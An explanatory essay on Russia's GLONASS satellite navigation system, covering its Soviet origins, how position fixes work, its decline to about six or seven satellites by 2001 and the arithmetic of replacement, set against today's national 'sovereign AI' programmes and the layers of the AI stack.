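# GLONASS's lapse and restoration as a precedent for national AI programmes

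## How satellite navigation works and what a national AI programme consists of

GLONASS is Russia's satellite navigation system, a set of satellites whose timed radio signals let a receiver work out where it is. The Soviet Union started developing it in 1976 as a counterpart to the American Global Positioning System (GPS) and launched the first satellite in October 1982. GPS, the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou also cover the whole globe. GLONASS is the only one of the four that a state has completed, let run down to a fraction of its size, and then completed again.

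According to Langley in *Innovation*, GLONASS had its full 24 working satellites in early 1996, as few as seven by 2002 (six during maintenance), and 24 again on 8 December 2011. It has stayed at or near that number since. Penn State's *GLONASS* gives a count of about seven already in 2001. The satellites had short working lives, and Russia did not pay to replace them in the late 1990s.

Many governments now back efforts to build or control artificial intelligence at home, to avoid depending on foreign and mostly American suppliers. GLONASS began in much the same way, as a second system, meaning one that a state builds to do what a foreign system already does. Such a system costs money every year, and in years without a crisis the foreign original does the job well enough. The history of GLONASS therefore raises the question of whether a national AI programme would decay as GLONASS did if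 its funding stopped, and whether a government that changed its mind ten years later could restore it. Russian officials already apply the AI debate's language of sovereignty to navigation. In June 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the state space corporation Roscosmos, named navigation among the areas where Russia has "absolute sovereignty", according to Interfax's *Roscosmos CEO* (2026).

### Four satellites, four unknowns

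Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. A position has three coordinates, such as latitude, longitude and height, so distances to three satellites would be enough if the receiver's clock were exact. In *How do GPS devices work?*, Leick starts with this simple case and then accounts for the clock's error.

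Satellites carry atomic clocks. A phone or a car has a cheap quartz one, and at the speed of light an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres. But the receiver times all the signals with the same clock at the same moment, so every distance is wrong by the same amount. That makes the clock error a single extra unknown, and a fourth satellite supplies the extra equation. For each satellite *i*:

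dᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·b

Here dᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's broadcast position, (x, y, z) the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns x, y, z and b. An ordinary quartz clock is good enough because the receiver works out its clock error each time, as Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* explains. The receiver can repeat the calculation every second or faster, so the method works in a moving vehicle. The receiver transmits nothing, so any number of people can use the system at once.

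### Why service falls away so fast

A receiver with three satellites in view cannot solve for all four unknowns. This happens more often when fewer satellites are working, and simple geometry shows why there is so little room to lose satellites.

At its altitude, a GLONASS satellite is more than five degrees above the horizon across about a third of the Earth's surface. Averaged over the globe, a receiver therefore has a third of the working satellites in view: eight out of 24, four out of 12, two or three out of seven. An average of four is far too low, because at any moment many places have fewer than four in view. Four satellites bunched in one part of the sky are also of little use, because their equations are nearly identical and a small timing error becomes a large position error. Engineers measure this effect with the "position dilution of precision", the factor by which the satellites'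 geometry multiplies errors in the measured distances.

*GLONASS Performances* (2011), an article on the European Space Agency's navigation reference site, counts service as available when that factor is six or less, using only satellites at least five degrees above the horizon. It lists the following figures for the years when Russia was rebuilding the constellation (all the system's satellites together).

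| Date | Working satellites | Available worldwide (% of time) | Available over Russia (% of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 9 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| January 2008 | 12 | 48 | 57.6 |
| January 2009 | 16 | 87.4 | 96.6 |
| January 2010 | 15 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| January 2011 | 22 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 January 2012 | 24 | 100 | 100 |

As the number of working satellites falls from 24 to 22, the system loses one percentage point of worldwide availability. Between 22 and 16, each lost satellite lowers availability by about two points, and below 16, by nearly ten. Availability fell by almost 14 points between January 2009 and January 2010 while the number of working satellites fell by just one, presumably because it also mattered which positions in orbit were empty.

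Russia does better than the world average on every line where the two differ. GLONASS orbits tilt steeply towards the poles, so the satellites spend more of their time over high latitudes. Continuous service is usually said to need 18 satellites for Russia alone and 24 for the globe.

Sergey Revnivykh of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, cited in Inside GNSS's *GLONASS*, said that the gap in worldwide navigation was 14 hours at the low point in 2001 and had shrunk to two hours by late 2005, when 13 satellites were working. He also said that Russia had coverage 98 per cent of the time, which is hard to square with the 57.6 per cent that ESA lists for 12 satellites. He probably used a looser test of coverage. If his 14 hours are a daily figure, seven satellites still gave about ten hours of service a day. By ESA's test, nine satellites gave less than five hours, and seven would presumably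 have given even less. The word "lapse" suits a period like that, when a system exists but has too few working parts to do what its owner built it for. The remaining satellites worked well, but there were too few for a ship's navigator to rely on.

### What GLONASS is made of

*The Global Navigation Satellite System GLONASS* (Polischuk, Kozlov and colleagues, 2002) lists satellites, ground control, rockets and users as the system's four elements. The group that wrote it included staff of the Russian space agency and of the company that makes the satellites.

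The full GLONASS constellation has 24 satellites at an altitude of 19,100 km in three orbital planes, eight to a plane. The planes are spaced 120 degrees apart around the Earth, and the satellites within each plane are 45 degrees apart. One orbit takes 11 hours and 15 minutes. A receiver distinguishes GLONASS satellites mainly by radio frequency, and GPS satellites by the code each one transmits.

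Ground control consists of a centre near Moscow and stations across Russia, which continuously track the satellites, correct their orbits and send up commands. They also synchronise the satellites' clocks with a hydrogen clock on the ground. The clocks on the first generation of satellites were stable to about five parts in ten trillion over a day, so a clock left uncorrected for that long could cause a distance error of roughly 13 metres. For most of the system's life, all the tracking stations were on former Soviet territory. Langley notes that this made the broadcast orbits and clock corrections slightly less accurate than a worldwide network would have. By April 2026, eleven stations were operating abroad, in Brazil, Venezuela and Europe, according to TASS (2026).

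The Proton rocket traditionally carried three GLONASS satellites at a time from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, and the smaller Soyuz has launched them singly from Plesetsk in northern Russia. GLONASS had hardly any users at first, even in the Soviet and Russian armed forces. Ordinary people began to use it in large numbers only around 2011, as a supplement to GPS, when phone makers started to fit chips that received both. At four stations that ESA lists, a receiver picked up eight GLONASS satellites on average, and 18 or 19 satellites with GPS added.

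### The AI stack

Most of GLONASS's history can be followed by counting its satellites. A national AI programme is a state-backed effort to control some or all of what AI services depend on. No single count can track such a programme, because its parts come from quite different industries. People in the field call these parts the AI stack, because each layer needs the ones beneath it.

Analysts divide the stack differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds talent, capital, research, governance and security to the common list of five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), because it thinks policy discussions often neglect them. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), lists seven layers. It combines chips and data centres as "compute infrastructure" and has separate layers for data,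 skills and governance. The difference matters little, and six layers are enough to follow what governments are doing.

Energy is the bottom layer. Training and running large models takes a lot of electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to more than double their consumption by 2030, to around 3 per cent of all electricity use. Countries with plenty of hydropower, sunshine or nuclear power start with an advantage.

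The next component is chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. The processing power they provide is called compute. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all the advanced chips.

Data centres house thousands of chips, with the power supply and networking to run them as one machine. Cloud companies rent out the capacity. Concentration is easiest to measure at this layer. Song and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and everybody else's at 10. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI.

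A model is a trained program. Its developer adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are known as frontier AI, and training one costs billions of dollars. The chips alone for Colossus 2, a supercomputer of the American company xAI, are likely to cost more than the $6 billion that the company raised in a 2024 funding round. It is cheaper to adapt an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run and modify it. Mistral in France and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates are examples. Language is one reason a country might want its own model. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, and Arabic less than 1 per cent.

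Applications use models in places such as hospitals, banks and tax offices. Song and colleagues argue that applications produce the economic and public value, so a country with good models but few applications would still fall behind. The last layer is skilled people: researchers, engineers, and officials who know enough to buy an AI system sensibly and check what it does. This layer may be the hardest to keep, because employers worldwide compete for the same people.

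A country can use a layer without owning it. It can rent compute abroad, download an open-weight model and write only the applications itself. The debate over sovereign AI is largely about how much of this dependence on others is safe.

### What governments mean by sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" has no settled meaning. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), found that governments and companies use the term for national language models, domestic chip factories and rules on where data must be stored.

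At one extreme, a national AI programme means self-sufficiency, with every layer of the technology supplied domestically. Meinhardt and colleagues call that practically impossible, and Song and colleagues say much the same of nearly all countries. Even the United States, which is far ahead on compute, depends on Taiwan for its best chips. China comes closest in intention, with its own models, chips and cloud companies under a single state strategy.

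Most governments are pursuing what CSET calls "partial sovereignty", in which they control some layers and rely on foreigners for others. CSET gives three reasons for wanting it: national interest, meaning security and prosperity; technological sovereignty, the wish to control sensitive data and critical infrastructure without relying on foreign technology; and soft power, or influence through standards and culture. India has all three motives, according to CSET. It pays for public compute and for models in Indian languages, and runs much of this on American chips and clouds. France mainly wants technological sovereignty and supports domestic model and cloud companies, also with largely American chips. Singapore builds models for Southeast Asian languages and gets its infrastructure from both American and Chinese firms.

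Song and colleagues offer a scheme for describing such mixtures. At each layer, a government can *control* through ownership or legal command, *steer* through regulation, purchasing and standards, or *depend* on foreign suppliers. A dependent country can be a "maker", which bargains for joint development or technology transfer, as Brazil has done in joint laboratories with China. It can also be a "taker", which adopts a foreign system whole and has little ability to change or even inspect it. They treat sovereignty as a matter of "agency and choice", which a country may have plenty of even if it owns little.

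That is a sensible description of how most states will have to live, but it is hard to apply as a standard because it is unclear what would show that a government had lost its agency. With GLONASS, anyone could count the satellites and see that the system had failed. A stricter test would be what a country could still run if its foreign suppliers withdrew.

The loose meaning of "sovereign AI" suits the companies that sell it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying in 2023 that every country needs sovereign AI, and such sales now reportedly bring the company about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under the label. They found that the products give buyers more control over data and local computing, but often change how buyers depend on these companies without ending that dependence.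 The American government promotes its own version. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments that they could have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control" by adopting the best of the American stack while their own companies caught up, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*.

In *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, Huynh (2026) contrasts the European Union with Malaysia. The EU has pursued sovereignty through a proposed law to keep foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work, accepting higher costs and, for a while, weaker tools. Malaysia instead hosts data centres run by both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba, so that it can always switch from one to the other.

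Satellite navigation has the same two extremes. Russia built its own satellites, rockets and control stations, though it has relied on foreign electronics more than the phrase "absolute sovereignty" suggests. Most other countries have what Malaysia is after, and paid almost nothing for it. Many of their citizens' phones can receive GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, and will find a position as long as one of the four operators keeps enough satellites working and leaves the signal on.

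## Why the Soviet Union built its own system

In the 1970s only the United States and the Soviet Union had navigation satellites, so no country could spread the risk of depending on others across four systems, as it can today. Both had built their satellites for their navies, and GLONASS grew out of the Soviet ones.

### Satellites for submarines

After Sputnik was launched in October 1957, a listener who knew his own position could work out the satellite's orbit from the changing frequency of its signal. *An Article about Creating the Global Navigation Satellite System GLONASS* (Startsev, 2016) traces satellite navigation to the reverse of this method, in which someone who knows the orbit can work out his own position.

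The US Navy built the first satellite navigation system, Transit, for the submarines that carried Polaris nuclear missiles. A submarine crew cannot aim a missile accurately without knowing its own position. The Soviet Union responded with a system for the same purpose. *The History of Creation and Development Prospects for Space Navigation in Russia* (Testoedov, Kosenko et al., 2013), written by engineers at the company that designs the GLONASS satellites, states that the motive was parity with the United States in nuclear weapons at sea.

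OKB-10, a Siberian design bureau, proposed a Soviet equivalent of Transit in 1963, although it had little information about the system. Officials were unenthusiastic, because approving the idea would have meant admitting that they had left satellite navigation out of their plans. The plans did include a communications satellite for the navy, which another bureau had not started on in four years. OKB-10 offered to build that satellite and add a navigation beacon. The combination also suited submarines, which could exchange messages and fix their position in one rise to periscope depth. The government agreed in September 1964, and the first satellite, Tsiklon, flew in November 1967.

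An improved version, Parus, entered service in 1976 with six satellites. Tsikada followed in 1979 with four, and served civilian ships as well. Testoedov and colleagues give these figures:

| | Tsiklon | Parus | Tsikada |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | 1967 | 1974 | 1976 |
| Design life (years) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Position error (metres) | 500–600 | 250 | 80–100 |
| Share of each orbit with the main navigation signal on | 25% | 50% | 100% |
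| Satellites launched | 25 | 97 | 20 |

Tsiklon and Parus could not transmit the navigation signal continuously because the radio relay used too much of their power. Tsikada had no relay. The bottom row also shows that the Soviet space industry built satellites that lasted a year or two at best and compensated by launching a great many of them, an approach that depended on continued funding for launches.

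### Why a ship could wait and an aircraft could not

All three systems relied on the Doppler effect, the same one that raises the pitch of an approaching siren and lowers it once the siren has passed. If a satellite transmits at frequency f₀, a receiver picks up

f = f₀(1 − v/c)

where c is the speed of light and v is the speed at which the satellite is moving away (negative while it approaches). The received frequency equals f₀ at the moment when the satellite is closest, and that moment shows how far along the satellite's track the receiver is. The frequency also drops more sharply if the satellite passes close by than if it passes far off to one side, so the steepness of the drop gives the sideways distance.

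A receiver had to follow a Tsikada satellite for five or six minutes to trace this curve, according to Startsev, and a Parus satellite for five to 15 minutes, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Tsyklon-B (Parus) satellites*. The wait for the next satellite was usually an hour and a half to two hours. Near the poles it was about 30 minutes, according to Chebotarev, Uspenskaya and Belov (2007), in *Information Satellite Systems*, the manufacturer's magazine.

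The method also gave only two coordinates. Moving a receiver up changes the curve in nearly the same way as moving it sideways, so the navigator had to know the height already, which is no problem at sea.

These limits mattered little to ships. At 20 knots a ship moves less than four kilometres in six minutes, and its navigator knows roughly how fast and in which direction. An airliner covers about 90 km in the same time, and well over 1,000 km before the next satellite arrives. Its crew would also want the system to give their altitude. A long-range ballistic missile flies for only about half an hour. A submarine's crew could use Tsiklon to find their position before firing a missile, but the system could not help guide the missile in flight.

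### From joint studies to a decree

By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet military wanted satellite navigation to guide its next ballistic missiles precisely, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica, an online reference work on spaceflight. In 1968 and 1969, research institutes of the Defence Ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the navy looked for a single system that would serve land, sea, air and space forces. Their work led to a requirements document in 1970.

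Sources differ on when development began. RussianSpaceWeb's *Uragan (GLONASS) satellite series* dates full-scale development to 1972, while Encyclopedia Astronautica reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers authorised development by decree in December 1976. Testoedov and colleagues do not mention that decree. They write that the designers produced technical proposals in 1976, added a supplement on "special applications" (presumably military ones) in 1977 and finished a draft design in 1978, and that the later work followed from a decree of 29 August 1979. The 1976 decree probably approved the project, and the 1979 one probably approved building what the designers had drawn up by then. Whichever date is right, the military waited years for a design after saying what it needed.

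The designers considered more than a hundred arrangements of satellites. A colleague recalled that Grigory Chernyavsky, a deputy head of the bureau, took the proposals into hospital with him and sent back his choice from there (Chebotarev et al.).

The designers wanted to keep four satellites in view of every user while paying for as few as possible. A higher satellite is visible from more of the Earth, but Startsev says that going above about 20,000 km does not further reduce the number of satellites needed. At that height, he says, 18 satellites guarantee four in view. The designers chose 24 to improve accuracy, so that a receiver could usually pick the best-placed four from a larger number.

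### Need, imitation and distrust

The best-documented motive is military need. The joint studies began five years before the GPS programme, and the requirements document came three years before it. So Soviet planners did not get the idea from GPS, though they may have known of earlier American research.

Sources differ on which service pushed hardest for the system. Johnson, in *GLONASS Spacecraft* (1994), says the Defence Ministry, especially the navy, conceived and promoted it in the early 1970s. The textbook *Understanding GPS* likewise says the first funding was for naval navigation and distributing accurate time. This is compatible with the missile guidance account, since many of the missiles were on submarines, but no source makes the connection.

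After the first launch, the state news agency told the Soviet public that the system was for locating civil aircraft, merchant ships and fishing boats, and it repeated this description for years. Testoedov and colleagues confirm that civilian use was part of the plan. But the announcement explains very little about why the state paid for GLONASS, because it left out the main customer, the military.

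Johnson thinks the Soviet Union copied GPS, writing of "mimicking" it, and he has good evidence. In September 1984 the GLONASS test satellites were in essentially the same pattern as the six GPS satellites of August 1980. Chebotarev and colleagues add that the Americans began with an arrangement like GLONASS's before they moved to six orbital planes.

Vasily Kazeev, one of the engineers who designed the satellite, told the same magazine that there was nothing to borrow from the Americans. Their electronics could work in open space, while Soviet electronics needed a sealed, air-filled container, and the rockets were different too. He also said the team felt it was competing with the Americans and wanted to build something better. Johnson's figures support his account, though Kazeev had an interest in denying that he had copied. A GLONASS satellite weighed up to 1,400 kg and its GPS counterpart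 840 to 930 kg. The Soviet Union could have copied the goal and orbits of GPS and still needed to design its own satellite.

Langley wrote in 1997 that GLONASS was "perhaps" a response to GPS, and twenty years later he still left open whether the Soviet Union was reacting to GPS or simply meeting its armed forces' need for something similar. The dates suggest a bit of both. The requirement was written in 1970, before the American programme started in 1973, but it did not lead to a decree until 1976. News of GPS would have been a strong argument for anyone in Moscow who was asking for money, as Transit had been in the 1960s. However, the influence of GPS is an inference. Testoedov and colleagues openly name parity as the reason for the first generation of Soviet navigation satellites, but they attribute GLONASS to the success of those satellites and the interest of new users.

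Fear of being cut off from a foreign system is the motive that most resembles today's talk of sovereign AI, but it has the least direct evidence. Neither the engineers' recollections nor the histories cite a Soviet official who worried about losing access to GPS. GPS was not yet available in December 1976, since its first satellite did not fly until 1978. The Soviet Union had already been excluded from Transit, an earlier American system, which according to Testoedov and colleagues was opened in 1967 to foreign civilian ships except those of the socialist countries. GPS was also a military system, and the United States could deliberately degrade its civilian signal.

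Military need is enough to explain why the Soviet Union wanted satellite navigation. Distrust explains why it could not use the American system. No general would rely on American satellites to guide nuclear missiles at the United States, though perhaps this was too obvious for anyone to write down. By contrast, most governments that now back national AI programmes already use foreign AI every day and worry about losing it.

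### Thirteen years of launches

The design bureau, by now renamed NPO PM, assigned production of the satellites to Polyot, a factory in Omsk that could build them in large numbers. When the first assemblies arrived for testing around 1980, some mechanical parts were of poor quality, including the devices that hold and release the solar panels. Mikhail Reshetnev, the head of NPO PM, had his own designers work on the parts, but the project still fell behind schedule. Years later he criticised the decision to transfer production.

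The first launch, on 12 October 1982, used a Proton rocket with room for three satellites, but it carried one satellite and two dummies of the same weight. According to Chebotarev and colleagues, only one satellite was ready. Testoedov and colleagues give a more flattering explanation, that the Soviet Union had no suitable smaller rocket and the dummies let engineers test the three-way release mechanism while they used each satellite to improve the next. The next six launches each carried one dummy, so a shortage at the first launch cannot fully explain the practice. American newspapers reported a satellite and two secret objects, and one of the engineers remembered with some pleasure how long the puzzle lasted. Histories still disagree about which of the three was the real satellite. Langley says it was Kosmos 1413, while Johnson's launch table lists Kosmos 1414.

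The early satellites failed quickly. Johnson calculates that the first ten worked for 14 months on average and the next six for about 17. By May 1985 the Soviet Union had put 11 real satellites into orbit but had filled only six positions, because many of the new satellites had to replace failed ones.

The next model had a design life of two years, and the Soviet Union launched 12 of them in 1987 and 1988. Half never reached a usable orbit. In April 1987 a Proton's upper stage failed and left three satellites far too low, and in February 1988 three more failed to separate from their upper stage. Launching three satellites on each rocket saved money, but a single failure could lose all three. The other six worked for nearly 22 months on average. From September 1988 the factory supplied a version designed to last three years.

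Ground controllers also needed to predict the orbits more precisely, since a receiver's calculated position can be no more accurate than the satellite positions used to calculate it. Two launches in 1989 therefore each used one of their three places for an Etalon satellite, a heavy metal ball 1.3 metres across with more than 2,000 reflectors and no radio or engine. Ground stations bounced lasers off it to learn how gravity and the pressure of sunlight move an object at that height.

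By April 1991 the Soviet Union had launched 44 real GLONASS satellites, according to Johnson's table, and about 12 were working. Flight testing ended in August, and the country dissolved in December.

### Why Russia finished it

Russia launched three more satellites in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, and three in July. The document to put GLONASS into official service went from office to office for two years before President Boris Yeltsin signed a decree on 24 September 1993, "without gratitude or appraisal", according to a complaint in the manufacturer's magazine. The system then had 12 satellites. Russia launched nine more in 1994 and nine in 1995. The last three went up on 14 December 1995 and entered service on 18 January 1996, so Russian histories usually date the full constellation to 1995, while Langley dates it to early 1996.

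The Soviet Union and then Russia had launched 71 real satellites by the time 24 were working at once. Russia launched 27 of them after the Soviet collapse, when it was struggling to pay for much else.

None of the histories gives the government's reasons for carrying on, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances. Momentum was probably a major factor. The Soviet goal, set in 1988, was to have 21 satellites by 1995, and Johnson, writing in November 1994, was struck that the project was "essentially on schedule" despite the turmoil. The factory, rockets and control stations already existed, and Yeltsin's decree had put a single organisation, the Military Space Forces, in charge. Stopping at half a constellation, or 12 satellites, would also have left only patchy service.

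GLONASS also had a new civilian justification. Johnson reports that support had spread from the Russian military to international civil bodies, and that the programme had close ties with the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. In March 1995 the Russian government formally offered both agencies long-term use of GLONASS. The offer gave the government a reason to complete the system, though it may equally have made the offer because the system was already close to completion.

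The offer attracted few users. *GLONASS History*, Russia's official account on glonass-iac.ru, calls the lack of civilian users and receivers a great drawback of the finished system.

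## The lapse of 1996 to 2001

Russia completed GLONASS in December 1995 and added no satellites to it for the next three years. Little changed at first, because most of the satellites were nearly new, but by the end of 2001 only six were in service.

### The count from year to year

Based on launch and withdrawal dates, GLONASS had 25 satellites in orbit on 1 January 1996, the 24 of the full constellation and one spare. The dates come from a list published by the International Laser Ranging Service, a network of stations that measure the distance to satellites with lasers. One withdrawal date is missing from that list and comes from a 2003 Japanese government paper on GLONASS.

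Controllers often counted a satellite for months after it had failed, so the official total overstates how many a receiver could use. The last column of the table below therefore gives the number of usable satellites at some point in each year. The 1997 figure comes from Langley. Those for 1998 and 1999 come from Gerald Cook and Elie Accad, who monitored GLONASS for the American aviation authority. They presented their work at a September 1999 workshop on an international tracking campaign, which Willis, Slater and colleagues (1999) describe in *The GLONASS IGEX-98 Campaign*. The 2000 figure comes from StrategyPage's *Space* (2000), a short news item that wrongly says GLONASS never reached 24 satellites. The 2001 figure comes from Anatoly Zak, who runs RussianSpaceWeb.

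| Year | Launched | Withdrawn | Left at year's end | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0 | 3 | 22 | 24 (January) |
| 1997 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 19 (May) |
| 1998 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 14 (September) |
| 1999 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 11 (September) |
| 2000 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 8 (before the October launch) |
| 2001 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 (December) |

A Proton rocket launched three satellites at 21:35 Moscow time on 30 December 1998, according to the official notice that Borjesson (1998) passed on in *Launch of >NEW< GLONASS sats!* the next day. Some accounts say that nothing was launched until 1999, probably because the satellites entered service in January and February of that year. Mikhail Lebedev, of the Russian Defence Ministry's information centre, told the September 1999 workshop that a lack of funds had kept Russia from adding any satellites for two years, although Lebedev's table lists the three new ones.

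Russia had launched 18 of the original 25 satellites between April 1994 and December 1995, so they wore out at about the same time. Controllers had withdrawn only two by the end of 1998, but they withdrew the other 16 over the next three years, including four in eight weeks in the autumn of 1999. By 30 December 2001 none of the original 25 was left, and GLONASS consisted entirely of satellites launched since the end of 1998.

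The Russian Aviation and Space Agency's *Status and Development of GLONASS* (2002) shows seven satellites in use on 26 June 2002, with four in the first orbital plane, none in the second and three in the third. A rocket delivers all its satellites to one plane, because moving them to another would take far more fuel than they carry. Russia had sent the launches of 1998 and 2001 to the first plane and the launch of 2000 to the third. The second plane received no new satellites between December 1995 and December 2006.

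### How many satellites a full constellation uses up

The number of satellites in service depends on how many the owner adds each year and how long each one lasts. In the long run,

N ≈ r × T

where N is the number in service, r is the replacement rate (new satellites per year) and T is the average working life in years. The same relation holds for anything that wears out and needs replacing, including the chips in a data centre.

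Russia guaranteed the satellites of the 1990s for three years. If they had lasted exactly that long, keeping 24 in service would have taken 24 ÷ 3 = 8 new satellites a year. The space agency gives their average life as 52.6 months, or 4.38 years, which lowers the requirement to about 5.5 a year. Lebedev of the Defence Ministry gave a similar figure at the 1999 workshop, where he said GLONASS needed at least two launches a year, each carrying three satellites. Russia had launched nine satellites in 1994 and nine more in 1995, a rate high enough to keep 24 in service even if each had lasted only three years.

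From 1996 to 2001 Russia launched nine GLONASS satellites, or 1.5 a year. Multiplying that rate by 4.38 gives 6.6 satellites, close to the actual number, which was six in December 2001 and seven in June 2002.

That match is closer than we should expect from such a rough check. The formula assumes that satellites have been replaced at a steady rate for long enough that the old ones are gone, but Russia launched in threes at irregular intervals and withdrew the last of its old satellites only at the end of 2001. The average life is also uncertain. The 18 satellites launched in 1994 and 1995 stayed officially in service for an average of 61 months, partly because controllers were slow to retire dead ones. Using 61 months gives between seven and eight satellites. With either figure, Russia could not have expected to keep even half a constellation at that launch rate.

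The problem was easy to ignore because skipping launches in 1996 saved the government money immediately but hardly affected service for more than a year. Russia lost only three satellites in the first year without launches. Langley reports that on 24 May 1997, with 19 satellites usable, the Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts still found them well placed for horizontal positioning 99 per cent of the time. By the time the loss of service was obvious, most of the remaining satellites were past their guarantee and Russia needed to replace nearly the whole system.

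### Why the launches stopped

In *Current Status and Plans for the Development of the GLONASS System* (2003), a paper submitted to ICAO, the UN aviation agency, Russia attributed the small number of satellites to insufficient funding from 1996 to 2000. Fortune's *What on earth is happening with Russia's GPS* (2009) also links the decline to the collapse of state revenue. Russian space spending is often said to have fallen by about 80 per cent over the 1990s, but that figure covers the whole space programme and does not show how much GLONASS lost.

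The 2002 budget gives some idea of what replacement would have cost. Vladimir Karnozov reported in *Flight International* that year that it set aside 1.65 billion roubles, about $53 million, to build and launch three satellites and do some development work. Two such launches a year would have cost roughly $100 million. That was a lot for the Russian government of the late 1990s, which defaulted on its domestic debt in August 1998, but not impossible for a state that wanted the system badly.

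Russia launched 27 GLONASS satellites between 1992 and 1995, when it was also poor, so poverty cannot fully explain the lapse. One difference is that Russia then had a deadline. Yeltsin's 1993 decree accepting the system into service required all 24 satellites by 1995. There was apparently no comparable deadline for maintaining the system after that. Among the later government policy documents that Lebedev lists, those of 1995 and 1997 concern civilian use. The first whose title mentions maintaining the system is an instruction from the president to the government in November 1998, nearly three years after the last launch.

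Russia's use of its rockets also suggests that GLONASS had a low priority. Inside GNSS reports that Russia let foreign customers' satellites go ahead of GLONASS at its launch sites, because it needed their money and expected a larger part in Europe's Galileo project. Russia therefore had rockets, but using them for GLONASS would have cost it money instead of earning it. Russia was also arguing with newly independent Kazakhstan over who should run, maintain and pay for the Baikonur launch site. The dispute probably mattered less than the shortage of money. GLONASS needed the Proton, which flew only from Baikonur, but if paying customers could still get launches, the dispute had not closed the site.

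Satellites were scarce as well. In September 1999 the Defence Ministry had two finished satellites in reserve and a third half built, according to Lebedev. A Proton rocket carried three, so the finished two were presumably being held until the third was ready. The next launch came 13 months later, whereas in 1994 and 1995 Russia had launched three satellites every four months.

Short working lives made all of this far more damaging. GLONASS satellites had a design life of three years, compared with seven and a half for GPS satellites, according to Inside GNSS. If GLONASS satellites had lasted exactly seven and a half years and Russia had launched them on the same dates, only three of the 18 launched in 1994 and 1995 would have expired by the end of 2001, all of them from April 1994. The other 15 and the nine launched later would have made a total of 24. The system would still have been incomplete,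 because some satellites would have failed early and others would have been in the wrong orbital planes, but it would have been in a far better state after those six years. Longer lives would not have maintained it indefinitely, since launching 1.5 satellites a year can sustain only about 11 if each lasts seven and a half years.

Russia was developing a longer-lived satellite, the GLONASS-M, which was supposed to last five to seven years. Langley wrote in July 1997 that Russia had expected to launch the first in 1995 but still had not done so. In September 1999 Lebedev described one as almost finished at the factory in Omsk, and a prototype flew in December 2001. The lack of money that stopped Russia from replacing its satellites probably also caused much of the delay to the GLONASS-M, which would have needed replacing less often.

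### Few users to complain

Langley estimated in 1997 that fewer than 10,000 GLONASS receivers were in use worldwide. Russia had promised the signal free of charge for 15 years, and ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, accepted the offer in 1996. The Russian government therefore lost no income from users as the constellation shrank, and ICAO could not make it launch more satellites.

Civilians who did use GLONASS usually had GPS to fall back on. Scientists in 26 countries set up 68 GLONASS receivers for a tracking campaign that Willis and colleagues organised in 1998 and 1999. Every receiver either picked up GPS as well or stood close to one that did. The campaign was planned for three months, but the results were good enough for some stations to carry on. The organisers still wrote that the constellation's future was neither very bright nor certain, and made their plans conditional on Russia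 maintaining the satellites. In July 2000, scientists meeting in Oslo were still discussing whether the follow-up project was worth continuing. Preiss (2000) added, in *GLONASS SATELLITES*, that two satellites had just returned to service.

The armed forces had the strongest reason to object, since GLONASS was their system, but there is little good evidence on how they coped. StrategyPage's *Space* (2011) states that Russian military personnel had "unofficially adopted GPS" since the 1990s, but it gives no source and does not say which units or how many. The claim is plausible, as civilian GPS was free and available all day. Even if true, it would show little about how missiles and aircraft navigated, and it would not show whether commanders were content to rely on an American signal in a war with the United States.

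### What users lost

Early in the lapse, GLONASS was still more accurate than civilian GPS. In the Lincoln Laboratory's test of May 1997, GLONASS positions were within 21 metres of the true horizontal position 95 per cent of the time. The figure for GPS was 48 metres, because the United States was deliberately degrading its civilian signal. Combining the two systems reduced the figure to 15 metres. GLONASS lost its advantage when the United States stopped the degradation in May 2000, and the Japanese government paper says that it had not been competitive since.

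The larger loss was in how much of the day the system could be used. Lebedev put average worldwide availability at 60 per cent or less in September 1999, when 11 satellites were usable. By 2002, Karnozov reported, four satellites were available for only an hour and a half to two hours a day in some remote regions, about eight hours in the tropics, and 10 to 12 hours over Russia and the North Atlantic. A surveyor could plan work around such gaps, but an airline pilot or a general could not.

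The remaining satellites also became less reliable. Satellites broadcast orbital data and clock corrections, which go out of date unless ground controllers renew them. Cook and Accad found that controllers had normally sent new clock data on every orbit and new orbital data on about every second one. In February 1998 the whole constellation went without new orbital data for about three days, with little effect on accuracy. But when controllers sent very few updates for about five days in June 1999, the distance error for one satellite grew from about 40 metres to more than 85 before they marked it as unusable. Another satellite's error reached 70 to 80 metres without any public warning.

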